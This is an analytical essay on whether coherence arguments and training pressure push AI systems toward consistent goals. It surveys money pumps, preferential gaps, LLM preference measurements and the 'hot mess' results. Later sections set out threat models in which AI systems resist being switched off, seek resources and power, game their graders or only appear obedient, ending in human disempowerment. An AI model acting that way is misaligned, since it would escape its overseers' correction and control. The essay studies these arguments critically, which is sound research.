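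Thornley's critic also challenged him to describe a "powerful, future-steering thing" that avoids dominated strategies but does not act like an expected utility maximiser. Thornley replied by asking the critic to imagine an agent as powerful as they liked, with a gap between B and each of A and A−. This is a fair answer to someone who thinks such an agent is impossible, but it isn't evidence that anyone could build one.

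### The contract argument

In 2019, John Wentworth argued that an agent with incomplete preferences is like a committee in which every member has a veto, and that it need not follow a dominated strategy. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, later persuaded him that this was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, present the new argument with an example in which they share a pizza and value the toppings as follows:

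| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David share a pizza. A few times, somebody offers to replace it with a randomly chosen one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. John vetoes anchovy if they have mushroom, and David vetoes pepperoni if they have anchovy.

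Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. John would stop vetoing the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would stop vetoing the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. One swap might come up more often than the other, which would make the contract unfair, so each gives way at random, with a probability set in the contract. Suppose the first swap would come up 30 times in a hundred pizzas and the second 60 times. If John always gives way and David does so half the time, then, ignoring any knock-on effects, they gain and lose 30 anchovy pizzas, and end up with 30 pepperoni pizzas in place of 30 mushroom ones, which they both prefer.

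Wentworth and Lorell argue that some pair of probabilities will always balance the swaps in this way. They conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to complete its preferences, and will keep doing so until it acts like a single utility maximiser.

Thornley replied that John and David miss out on pepperoni only because they consider one swap at a time. If they knew that accepting anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they could accept both swaps and would need no contract. Under his proposed Caprice Rule, an agent with foresight makes swaps like these without completing its preferences. If John and David could not foresee the second offer, they would never find out what they had missed, so missing it would not give them a reason to change.

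The contract argument works better if someone else completes the agent's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their example is odd, because John and David think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest that a far-sighted designer or a training process might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but points out that completing the preferences does not always help.

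Suppose that half the time, an agent offered A or B could get an improved version of A later by choosing B now. The other half of the time, it could get an improved version of B by choosing A. The agent can't tell which case it is in. If it chooses A with probability *p*, the probability that it misses an improvement on what it chose is

$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

The designer can't change this by making the agent always choose A or always choose B. If the first case has probability 0.6 and the second 0.4, an agent that always chooses B misses out only 40 per cent of the time. To do better, the designer has to give the agent foresight, and then it can use the Caprice Rule.

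Wentworth and Lorell add that two people who expect different offers may not find a contract they both like. Their argument gives a reason to expect some short-sighted systems to have more complete preferences, depending on which offers they are likely to receive. It does not show that an agent has to complete its preferences to avoid dominated strategies.

### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's policy cannot handle the lottery ticket because it compares single options. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replaces it with a rule about plans, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are still available and acceptable to it. It rules out any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier point, and picks any of the rest. The rule never makes the agent choose against its preferences. Petersen proves that an agent who follows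 it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when the outcomes are uncertain. The owner of the losing ticket can sell it for £10, because "buy the ticket, and sell it if it loses" was an acceptable plan from the start.

These theorems don't require transitive preferences. They use a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency. Under this condition, an agent that likes each option in a chain at least as much as the next must not strictly prefer the last to the first. An agent can meet this condition if it prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had already argued that rational preferences need only be consistent in this sense.

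So an agent can have a preferential gap without ever following a dominated strategy. But Petersen's theorems cover only agents that follow the rule, and a real system with gaps might not follow it.

Some people also worried that an agent following the rule would gradually come to act as if its preferences were complete, which they called trammelling. Petersen and Eric Chen answered with the example of a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have chosen the water. A critic in the comments replied that some purposes, such as getting an AI system to accept shutdown, depend on what the agent does after it has chosen a plan. On this view, the rule makes the agent complete its preferences all at once, at the start.

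They are both right about the mule. A hundred identical mules would probably split between the two directions, and adding a little hay to the bale would not send them all there, whereas it would if they were indifferent. But a single mule that has already set off may be as hard to turn round as one that prefers hay.

Petersen also proves limits on trammelling when an agent keeps discovering choices it had not foreseen. If these choices offer no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. If they do, one result concerns outcomes that fall into classes, where the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. The number of outcomes between which the agent still chooses arbitrarily is then always at least the number of classes.

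Ordinary gaps may not fit this condition. Adding one dollar to the egg doesn't settle the owner's choice between the egg and the album, but adding a million dollars probably would. The owner could then compare the egg plus a million dollars to both the egg alone and the album, but still couldn't compare the egg alone to the album. In that case the outcomes don't divide into separate classes, so this limit does not apply.

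### When it is unclear which option is dominated

Preferential gaps can also make it hard to say which option is dominated. Suppose somebody tosses a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets the egg and which gets the album, then adds a dollar to the left box. Each box is equally likely to hold the egg or the album, but the left box also holds a dollar, so it seems clearly better.

But however the coin landed, you have no preference between what is in the two boxes. One contains the egg and the other the album, and a dollar isn't enough to make you prefer either. So if you take the right-hand box, you will certainly not get something you like less than what was in the left-hand one.

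*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* defends the first line of reasoning, on which you should prefer the left box. You can prefer it without closing the gap. If a set of utility functions represents your preferences, each function gives the left box a higher average utility, because that box contains the extra dollar either way.

### Where Bales thinks the argument fails

Bales also rejects the argument from exploitation to expected utility, but he disagrees with Thornley about where it goes wrong. He thinks all three of its premises are false or unsupported: that an agent violating any of the four axioms is open to exploitation, that advanced AI will not be exploitable, and that knowing advanced AI maximises expected utility would help us predict what it will do.

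Bales accepts that there are exploitation arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but not for continuity, for which Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some terrible outcome, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk of it. The agent reduces its risk each time, so it does not suffer a guaranteed loss, though its behaviour may seem strange. Bales thinks an AI system might behave like this if it cared about wellbeing and considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad.

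Against the second premise, he argues that becoming immune to money pumps may not be worth the resources it takes. Somebody can pump an agent only if they know its preferences, want to exploit them and have suitable goods to trade. Such a person could often use fraud, threats or better information instead, and satisfying the axioms does not protect against those. Satisfying the axioms also takes computing power and development effort that could make the system better at something else.

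A company board that decides by majority vote can have cyclic preferences even if each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to plan Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Their board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies use majority votes and survive in competitive markets, so either few people exploit such cycles or voting has benefits that make up for the losses.

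Bales also gives a reason a system that can redesign itself might keep a cycle in its preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor without the cycle must lack at least one of these preferences. It might, for example, prefer A to C and be willing to pay to swap C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its preferences the successor would be paying for something worse. This counts against Omohundro's prediction that self-improving systems will remove their own vulnerabilities, though a system that kept losing money because of the cycle might still accept the change.

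His objection to the third premise is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, an agent that pays a penny each time to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple seems to have cyclic preferences. But it may have wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case it spent its money well. As with Thornley's ice cream example, we need to know what the agent cares about before we can say it has made a mistake.

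Bales still gives expected utility theory a role in thinking about AI. He suggests a weaker claim, that losses from exploitation will push advanced systems closer to maximising expected utility than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet or in which others are likely to exploit them. To get predictions from this claim, we would have to make and defend assumptions about which goals such systems will have. He thinks these assumptions might tell us more than the formal theory does. He recommends using several models together, including game theory and informal ideas about goal-directedness, and treating each as limited evidence.

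### What dominance does rule out

Dominance is a much better argument against cycles of strict preference. In Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, someone with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings pays a penny for one swap, accepts two more for free, and ends up with the slice they started with. Like Omohundro's traveller, but unlike the owner of the egg, they could avoid the loss only by refusing a swap they wanted to make.

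The problem arises even without a trader. Whichever of the three slices this person takes from a table, they leave behind one they like better. Someone whose preferences have gaps but no cycles can always choose an option from a finite set without leaving behind one they like better.

A person with cyclic preferences might foresee the three swaps and refuse the first. Philosophers have known since about 2000 of a money pump that works against agents who use backward induction, but it requires an agent to expect that it will choose rationally in the future even after it has chosen irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) presents a version designed to avoid this requirement.

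Arguing from dominance to transitivity is harder. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump works only against cycles of strict preference, so it doesn't affect a coffee drinker who can't taste an extra half-spoonful of sugar but dislikes a whole one. Gustafsson extended the argument to such cases in 2010 by replacing the options with lotteries and adding a principle about choice under uncertainty.

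One of Thornley's commenters tried to construct a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. The agent might choose C over A, then pay a penny to swap C for B and another to swap B for A. Thornley replied that the pump fails if the agent knows the trades in advance and uses backward induction. It could see that choosing C would leave it with A and two pence less, so it would choose A at the start.

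An agent that cares about what it ends up with has a reason to avoid cycles of strict preference, because they can lead it to make dominated choices. The company boards show that it might not act on this reason when cycles rarely leave it worse off. Avoiding dominated choices does not give it a similar reason to have complete preferences, because it can avoid them with incomplete preferences by remembering what it has turned down and planning ahead.

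Experiments could help show whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences anyway. Researchers could give many copies of a system the same choice between A and B, then improve A slightly and repeat the test with new copies. If the copies were split at first and nearly all chose A after the improvement, this would suggest that the system had been indifferent between A and B. If they remained split, the system might have a gap in its preferences, though researchers would have to rule out intransitive preferences and random error. They could then offer the two-step money pump to versions of the system with and without a memory of earlier trades.

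Repeating these tests on more capable systems would show whether gaps shrink as capability increases. If they shrank even in systems that could remember their trades and plan ahead, the cause would have to be something other than the threat of dominated choices, perhaps training.

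## Do training and competition push AI systems toward coherent goals?

An agent can have preferential gaps without losing anything by them, but the systems people build might still end up with coherent goals. Developers keep the versions of a model that perform well and discard the others, and customers choose among finished products in much the same way. If incoherence usually hurts performance, this selection pressure will tend to reduce it, even if no theorem guarantees that it will disappear. That would support the coherence argument without relying on a theorem, though how much support it gives depends on how strong the pressure is and what exactly it favours.

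### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah's criticism of coherence arguments seems to defeat the argument that training and competition push AI systems toward coherent goals. If every possible behaviour is already coherent, pressure toward coherence can't change how a system behaves.

His construction works for any policy. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the next action, and define

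$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, and any departure scores less, so the agent maximises *U*. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. It maximises a utility function of this kind, and nobody can exploit it, but it is no threat. Someone who knows only that a future machine will maximise expected utility can't tell whether it will build factories or twitch.

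Shah also asked readers to imagine a deterministic universe that an AI system could predict perfectly. That universe would have no lotteries, so little of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would apply except transitivity. A powerful AI system would presumably be just as dangerous there, and Shah found it hard to believe that anyone could derive the danger from transitivity.

The construction depends on letting the utility function score whole histories. If it could score only snapshots of the world, a traveller who paid to drive in a circle would clearly have made a mistake, because the world would be the same except that they had less money. But snapshots leave out a lot that people care about, such as whether someone earned their money or stole it. Scoring histories captures these things, but then any behaviour maximises some utility function. Richard Ngo examined both options in *Coherent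 behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) and concluded that Shah was broadly right, though Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions he had used.

The axioms apply equally well whether the outcomes an agent ranks are snapshots of the world or whole histories, so they don't determine what the agent cares about. To predict its behaviour, we have to add an assumption, such as that the agent values some resource, like money, only for what it can buy.

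One reply in the later discussion was that training supplies this assumption. Reinforcement learning usually rewards results, so a policy that runs in circles will score worse, and training will remove it. A defender of Shah agreed that this is a perfectly good argument but pointed out that it is about how people train AI systems. It needs the premise that training makes outcomes matter to the system, which no coherence theorem provides.

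### Grace's reply

Grace thinks Shah's objection confuses what is possible with what is likely. A fair coin and a biased coin can both produce any sequence of a hundred tosses, but ninety heads would still be strong evidence of bias. Likewise, pressure toward coherence could make some behaviour much more common without making any behaviour impossible.

Her second point is that coherence constrains an agent's behaviour together with the preferences and beliefs that produce it. An agent may be failing by its own standards even if an observer can invent a utility function that fits what it did. She imagines an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes $1 off for agreeing to use the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. The assistant might have wanted exactly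 this sequence of purchases, but if it wanted its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, it has wasted a dollar a week, and both the assistant and the owner have a reason to change how it decides.

She makes the same point with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy where they are, while the couple in the other are stuck because one wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but we can expect the second couple to drive off once they settle their argument.

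Grace describes three ways incoherence could lead to change. An agent might correct its own preferences, its makers might build or select for more coherent agents, or coherent agents might do better in competition. She works through only the first in detail and expects the other two to be similar.

AI Impacts gives a rough list of conditions for an agent to correct inconsistent preferences. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which could be hard if the problem lies in how a great many preferences fit together. The realistic chance of a loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The agent must respond to that chance by becoming more coherent, instead of concluding that the loss was fine because each step looked good. It must also be able to change its own preferences. Today's language models generally fail this last condition because they can't rewrite the numbers that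 determine their behaviour, but a system that helped train its successor might meet it.

Makers can change a system much more easily, but they want it to serve them, and coherence is only part of that. Suppose an assistant values a red ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. Its preferences are coherent, but its owner, who would never pay $13 for a red ball, will want to change it. An owner with inconsistent wishes might even prefer an assistant that shares them.

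Competition has a similar limitation. A bank wants a trading program that makes money but also obeys the law and leaves alone any accounts it isn't authorized to use. Chess programs beat every human player while considering only legal moves. A system can therefore win customers by being very consistent within a narrow task, without having goals about the rest of the world. This may change if buyers start to want systems that run whole businesses.

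### Toward goals, but how strongly?

Grace thinks that greater coherence is unlikely to just make a system better at twitching, a problem that Shah's twitching robot raises for her argument. If an agent's choices treat a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, the easiest repair is to settle on a figure such as twelve, which makes the agent less wasteful but otherwise changes it little. It would be odd for the agent to start valuing one particular sequence of red and blue balls instead. A less wasteful agent also has more effect on the world, just as a company achieves more under one chief executive than under three who take turns reversing each other's decisions.

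If a system starts with ordinary goals such as money or clicks, becoming more coherent will probably make it better at achieving them. This seems plausible, but it assumes that the system has preferences of the relevant kind. Critics complained that Grace never explains what makes something inside a machine a preference, and that her closest attempt relies on how the agent tends to act. Without such an explanation, it is hard to check whether a system is incoherent in her sense or only appears to be.

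Grace admits that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Humans have been under it for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent. Her example is the Allais paradox. Many people would take £1 million for certain over a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of £1 million, a 10 per cent chance of £5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10 per cent chance of £5 million to an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. The second decision is the same as the first, except that an 89 per cent chance of £1 million has been replaced in both options by an 89 per cent chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, that change should not affect which option people prefer.

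Evolution may have been slow to remove the inconsistency because it could not easily change the relevant parts of the brain, or because the inconsistency rarely did people much harm. The first explanation would not protect AI systems from the pressure toward coherent goals, since engineers can retrain a model in weeks, but the second might.

### Selection theorems

John Wentworth has proposed a research programme to replace such guesses with mathematics. It seeks what he calls selection theorems, which are results about what kind of agent a process such as evolution, machine learning or a market will favour across a broad class of environments.

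One of his examples is the Kelly criterion, a result about repeated betting. Suppose a gambler can bet any part of their money, at even odds, on a coin that comes up in their favour 60 per cent of the time. Betting everything on each toss gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler has a more than 99 per cent chance of being broke after ten tosses. Betting a fifth of their money each time makes it grow by about 2 per cent a toss in the long run, the fastest rate possible. After many tosses, gamblers who bet a fifth will almost certainly hold most of the money. They act as if they wanted to maximise the average logarithm of their wealth, whether or not they have that goal in mind.

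Wentworth counts the coherence theorems as selection theorems too, but concedes in *Selection Theorems* that they don't directly concern selection. They show that some other strategy dominates an agent's strategy, and we then expect the better one to be selected if all else is equal. Often all else isn't equal. The better strategy may take more computing power to find, or training may never include a situation in which it does better.

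*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this difficulty by starting from an agent's performance instead of assuming that it has coherent preferences. The paper proves that any agent good enough at a wide range of tasks must have learned how its environment works, even if it sometimes fails.

Their agent receives a goal and acts on it. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps to complete in order, or a choice between two such sequences. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would achieve some goal 80 per cent of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 achieves it at least 72 per cent of the time.

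Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some probability *P*. We can set the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can commit itself at the start to the door opening at most 60 times in 100 presses, or to its opening more than 60 times, and then press the button. A competent agent will usually commit to the likelier result. If we repeat this with 61, 62 and so on, its choice will switch somewhere near the true figure, so its choices reveal an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is at most

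$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the door opens 70 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps must encode this probability to within about 7 percentage points. For goals of 1,001 steps, it must be accurate to within about 2 points, and even an agent with a failure rate of one half must be accurate to within 3. But an agent that pursues only immediate results may choose perfectly without having learned any of the probabilities.

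The theorem assumes that the agent observes everything relevant and stays within a set failure rate on every goal the proof uses. Richens and colleagues also tested their method on agents that broke the second assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. It would therefore have been a mistake to dismiss the conclusion for these agents because the theorem did not apply.

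Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, has since proved versions that need good performance only on average. They also cover agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. The proofs rest on a simple fact about bets. If the better of two options succeeds with probability ½ + *m* and the other with probability ½ − *m*, an agent that picks the wrong one with probability *w* loses a fraction

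$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

of the success it could have had. With options that succeed 80 and 20 per cent of the time, an agent that loses only 3 per cent must be choosing wrongly just 4 per cent of the time. With options at 51 and 49 per cent, it could choose wrongly three times in four and lose the same 3 per cent. Good performance therefore forces an agent to draw the distinctions that matter for its tasks and no others. Nayebi makes the same point about distinctions that the goals never test.

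Both results are about knowledge. The experimenter supplies the goals, and the theorems don't imply that an agent will have any of its own. But Nayebi's observation about bets probably carries over to preferences. Training can remove an inconsistency only if that inconsistency worsens the system's performance during training. A model could learn to trade very consistently in a simulated market and still have unsettled preferences about being switched off, if nothing in its training depended on them.

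### Natural selection among AI systems

In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a broader argument from competition. He borrowed three conditions for evolution by natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later generations must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others. These conditions do not require genes. AI systems differ from each other, developers build new ones from the designs and data of the old, and successful systems get copied and imitated. Hendrycks concluded that competition between companies and between armies would favour selfish AI systems, which gain influence and are hard to switch off.

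The conditions seem to hold, at least roughly, and small advantages can add up. Suppose half of all systems have some trait, and those systems spread 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. Their share rises to only 52 per cent after one generation, but to 72 per cent after ten and more than 99 per cent after fifty. These gains accumulate only if the trait survives from one generation to the next, which it won't if each round of training scrambles it.

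The main objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people do the selecting. The process that turned wolves into dogs met all three of Lewontin's conditions, and breeders used it to make the animals tamer. If customers avoid AI systems that resist instructions, selection will favour obedience. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where people can't see what they are selecting, since a system that only appears obedient would sell just as well. It is also stronger where a company feels it must adopt whatever its rivals have adopted. Lewontin's conditions imply that traits which help a system spread will become more common, but we have to find out separately which traits those are and how often either situation will arise.

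*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which Hendrycks also co-authored, is the best-known attempt to measure coherence in language models. It includes a preliminary test of whether models favour outcomes in which AI systems like themselves multiply, which found a moderate tendency to do so. However, the test measures what models choose when asked, and a trait can spread without anyone wanting it to.

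### How coherent are the preferences of language models?

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 language models and asked which event each model would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect a model's answer, they asked each question in both orders and combined the results.

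They then looked for utilities that would reproduce the answers. Their model gives each outcome *x* an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for some inconsistency. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are ½, for instance, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time. The better these utilities predict choices that played no part in the calculation, the more coherent the preferences.

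Larger models did better on nearly every test. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with the quarter expected from coin tosses. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time when asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. They also tended to dislike outcomes in which their own strong preferences were reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist having their values changed.

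These results are better evidence of transitivity than of completeness, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't reply that it has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that splits its answers evenly could be indifferent or have a preferential gap. Distinguishing the two requires something like Thornley's sweetening test.

The results also don't show that selection pressure made the models coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have similar utilities, and suspect that the models learned them from overlapping training text. People who write about poverty or disease mostly agree on which outcomes are worse, so a model that learned to imitate them might acquire a consistent ranking even if inconsistency had never put it at a disadvantage.

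Other researchers have since replicated the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94 per cent of new choices on average, and never less than 88 per cent. But the study also found a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. A model can rank outcomes consistently without having any motive to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

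*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices between actions with uncertain results. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. So a model's actions may follow a pattern, but perhaps a different one from its answers to a questionnaire.

Consistency can also depend on whether we ask a model to rank things or to price them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate what a described person would pay for various things. If the person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should be willing to pay £10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' estimates did not fit together in this way, and Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function could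 faithfully summarise them. This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging somebody else's preferences, and because a model could rank the lamp above the clock every time and still give inconsistent prices.

### Do smarter systems become a "hot mess"?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, suggested in 2023 that coherence might fall as intelligence rises. He had volunteers list 60 animals, people, organisations and machine learning models. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he described partly as how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour. Within each category, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

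The raters in Sohl-Dickstein's survey were scientists he knew, and they disagreed widely about coherence. They may also have rated clever creatures as less coherent because such creatures are harder to understand. A crow might be pursuing a sensible aim that no observer has noticed, whereas a sea anemone does so little that its behaviour is easy to explain. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and pointed out that an entity could become less coherent and still get more done. An entity with 100 units of ability that puts 30 per cent of them toward one goal will achieve more than one with 10 units that puts 80 per cent toward it.

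He and four colleagues have now tested the idea with language models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts. Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an average squared error of 16, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1. The researchers used related formulas for multiple-choice questions and for programming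 tasks, where they looked at which tests the model's code passed.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, with at least 30 attempts at most questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more incoherent.

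Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions and somewhat less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance with increasing network size, which suggests that added size helped the networks learn the right goal more than it helped them pursue it consistently.

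Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements support this less well than it may seem, because error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as models' behaviour becomes more consistent. Suppose a small model has 50 units of squared bias and 50 of variance, and a larger one has 5 and 15. Error-incoherence rises from 50 to 75 per cent, but the larger model's answers vary much less.

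Hägele and colleagues also measure distance from the right answer, which is different from the consistency of a system's goals. A student may guess a different answer to a chemistry question each time and still be single-minded about passing the exam. Hägele and colleagues believe that, for their tasks, the training objective did not differ meaningfully from the intended one. They acknowledge that where training rewards the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as models improve and their other errors shrink.

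To explain their results, they observe that very few possible systems act as optimisers of a fixed goal, so a model is unlikely to become one without considerable effort. This is a counting argument, like Krakovna and Kramar's about shutdown, and it has the same weakness, which is that training doesn't produce systems at random. Developers are working hard to get models to complete long tasks, and the dispute is over whether that work amounts to the effort required.

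When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A system that checks its own work might reduce its variance in a similar way. Averaging is harder when a system acts in the world, because it usually can't undo one attempt before making the next. All the models in the study date from 2025, so somebody needs to repeat the experiments on current ones.

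### Christiano's argument from training incentives

People can worry about the effects of training without claiming that it produces expected utility maximisers. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, argued that machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can easily measure. It could therefore produce systems that, for example, reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. He also thought training could produce systems that seek influence, since such systems would have a reason to score well.

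Christiano cites no theorem in this argument. A model could game its grading even if it had preferential gaps, broke the independence axiom and gave inconsistent prices for lamps and clocks. A proof that no real system satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would therefore not weaken his argument. The argument is also consistent with the findings about variance, because it concerns the case that Hägele and colleagues set aside, in which training rewards something other than what people want.

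This argument still needs its own support. Gaming a measure is very different from seizing power, and whether one leads to the other depends on how capable models become and how well people can supervise them. Critics could challenge the argument by showing that models that exploit their graders in training stop doing so elsewhere, or that better grading eliminates the behavior.

### Experiments that could measure the pressure

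Researchers could measure the pressure toward coherence by training copies of the same model to trade goods over many steps in two environments. Other traders would exploit any cycle in the model's preferences in the first environment but not in the second, so cycles would reduce the model's reward only in the first. The difference in how quickly cycles disappeared, compared with how much reward was lost to them, would show how strongly training responds to losses of a given size.

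The researchers would then need to test the trained models on choices unrelated to trading. If cycles disappeared there too, training would seem to produce a general tendency toward coherence. If they disappeared only in trading, where they had led to losses, we could infer little about how a model would behave in situations its training never covered, and most of the worrying predictions are about such situations.

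A second comparison could separate the effects of selection pressure from those of imitation. Most language models first learn to predict text, then undergo reinforcement learning on tasks. If the method of Mazeika and colleagues showed the same coherence before and after reinforcement learning, the models probably got it from the text. A large increase during reinforcement learning would suggest selection, particularly if the increase was greatest in models trained on long tasks.

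Studies of successive models should also report bias and variance separately, on tasks of fixed difficulty, so that readers don't mistake a fall in error for a rise in incoherence. They should test whether a model's measured preferences predict what it does when acting on them takes effort or means giving something up. The effect of competition may be the hardest to measure, because companies choose AI systems for price, speed and reputation as well as behavior. Records of which systems companies keep and which they replace would at least show whether they notice incoherence and whether they pay more to avoid it.

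## Does the case for AI power-seeking survive without the theorems?

Even an AI system with inconsistent preferences may have a use for money, computers and freedom from interference. In 2008, more than a decade before Turner and colleagues published their theorem about power, Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would try to get such things. So the informal argument didn't originally depend on the theorem, but critics doubt that it can support its conclusion alone.

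### The informal argument

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces the argument to a few conditional sentences about the chess robot from his 2008 talk. If the robot can't play chess after someone turns it off, it should try to stay on. He gives similar reasons for it to acquire resources, copy itself, improve its algorithms and resist any change to its goal. Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands the point about staying on and explains it to his friends.

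None of this requires the robot to be optimal or to maximise expected utility. It could have preferential gaps about everything else, as long as it prefers playing more chess to playing less. The agent that Thornley hopes to build escapes the argument only because it has a preferential gap between staying on and shutting down. Omohundro also allows for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

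These sentences are about what the robot should do. To predict what it will do, we must also assume that it notices what would help and acts on it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that more intelligent agents are more likely to notice, so we could predict some of a superintelligent agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. His claim about survival covers agents whose goals extend some way into the future, even if they have no survival instinct. Bostrom observes that people have no natural drive to fill out tax returns, but they do it because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with most other things they want.

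The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built these ideas into a longer argument about the real world, which Thorstad summarises. The argument holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents, and people will have strong incentives to do so. It will be much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. Some systems with the wrong goals will seek power over people, and the problem will grow until humanity is disempowered, which will be an existential catastrophe. Instrumental convergence supports this argument by giving systems with the wrong goals a reason to seek power, and by suggesting that developers will struggle to find useful goals that power would not help achieve.

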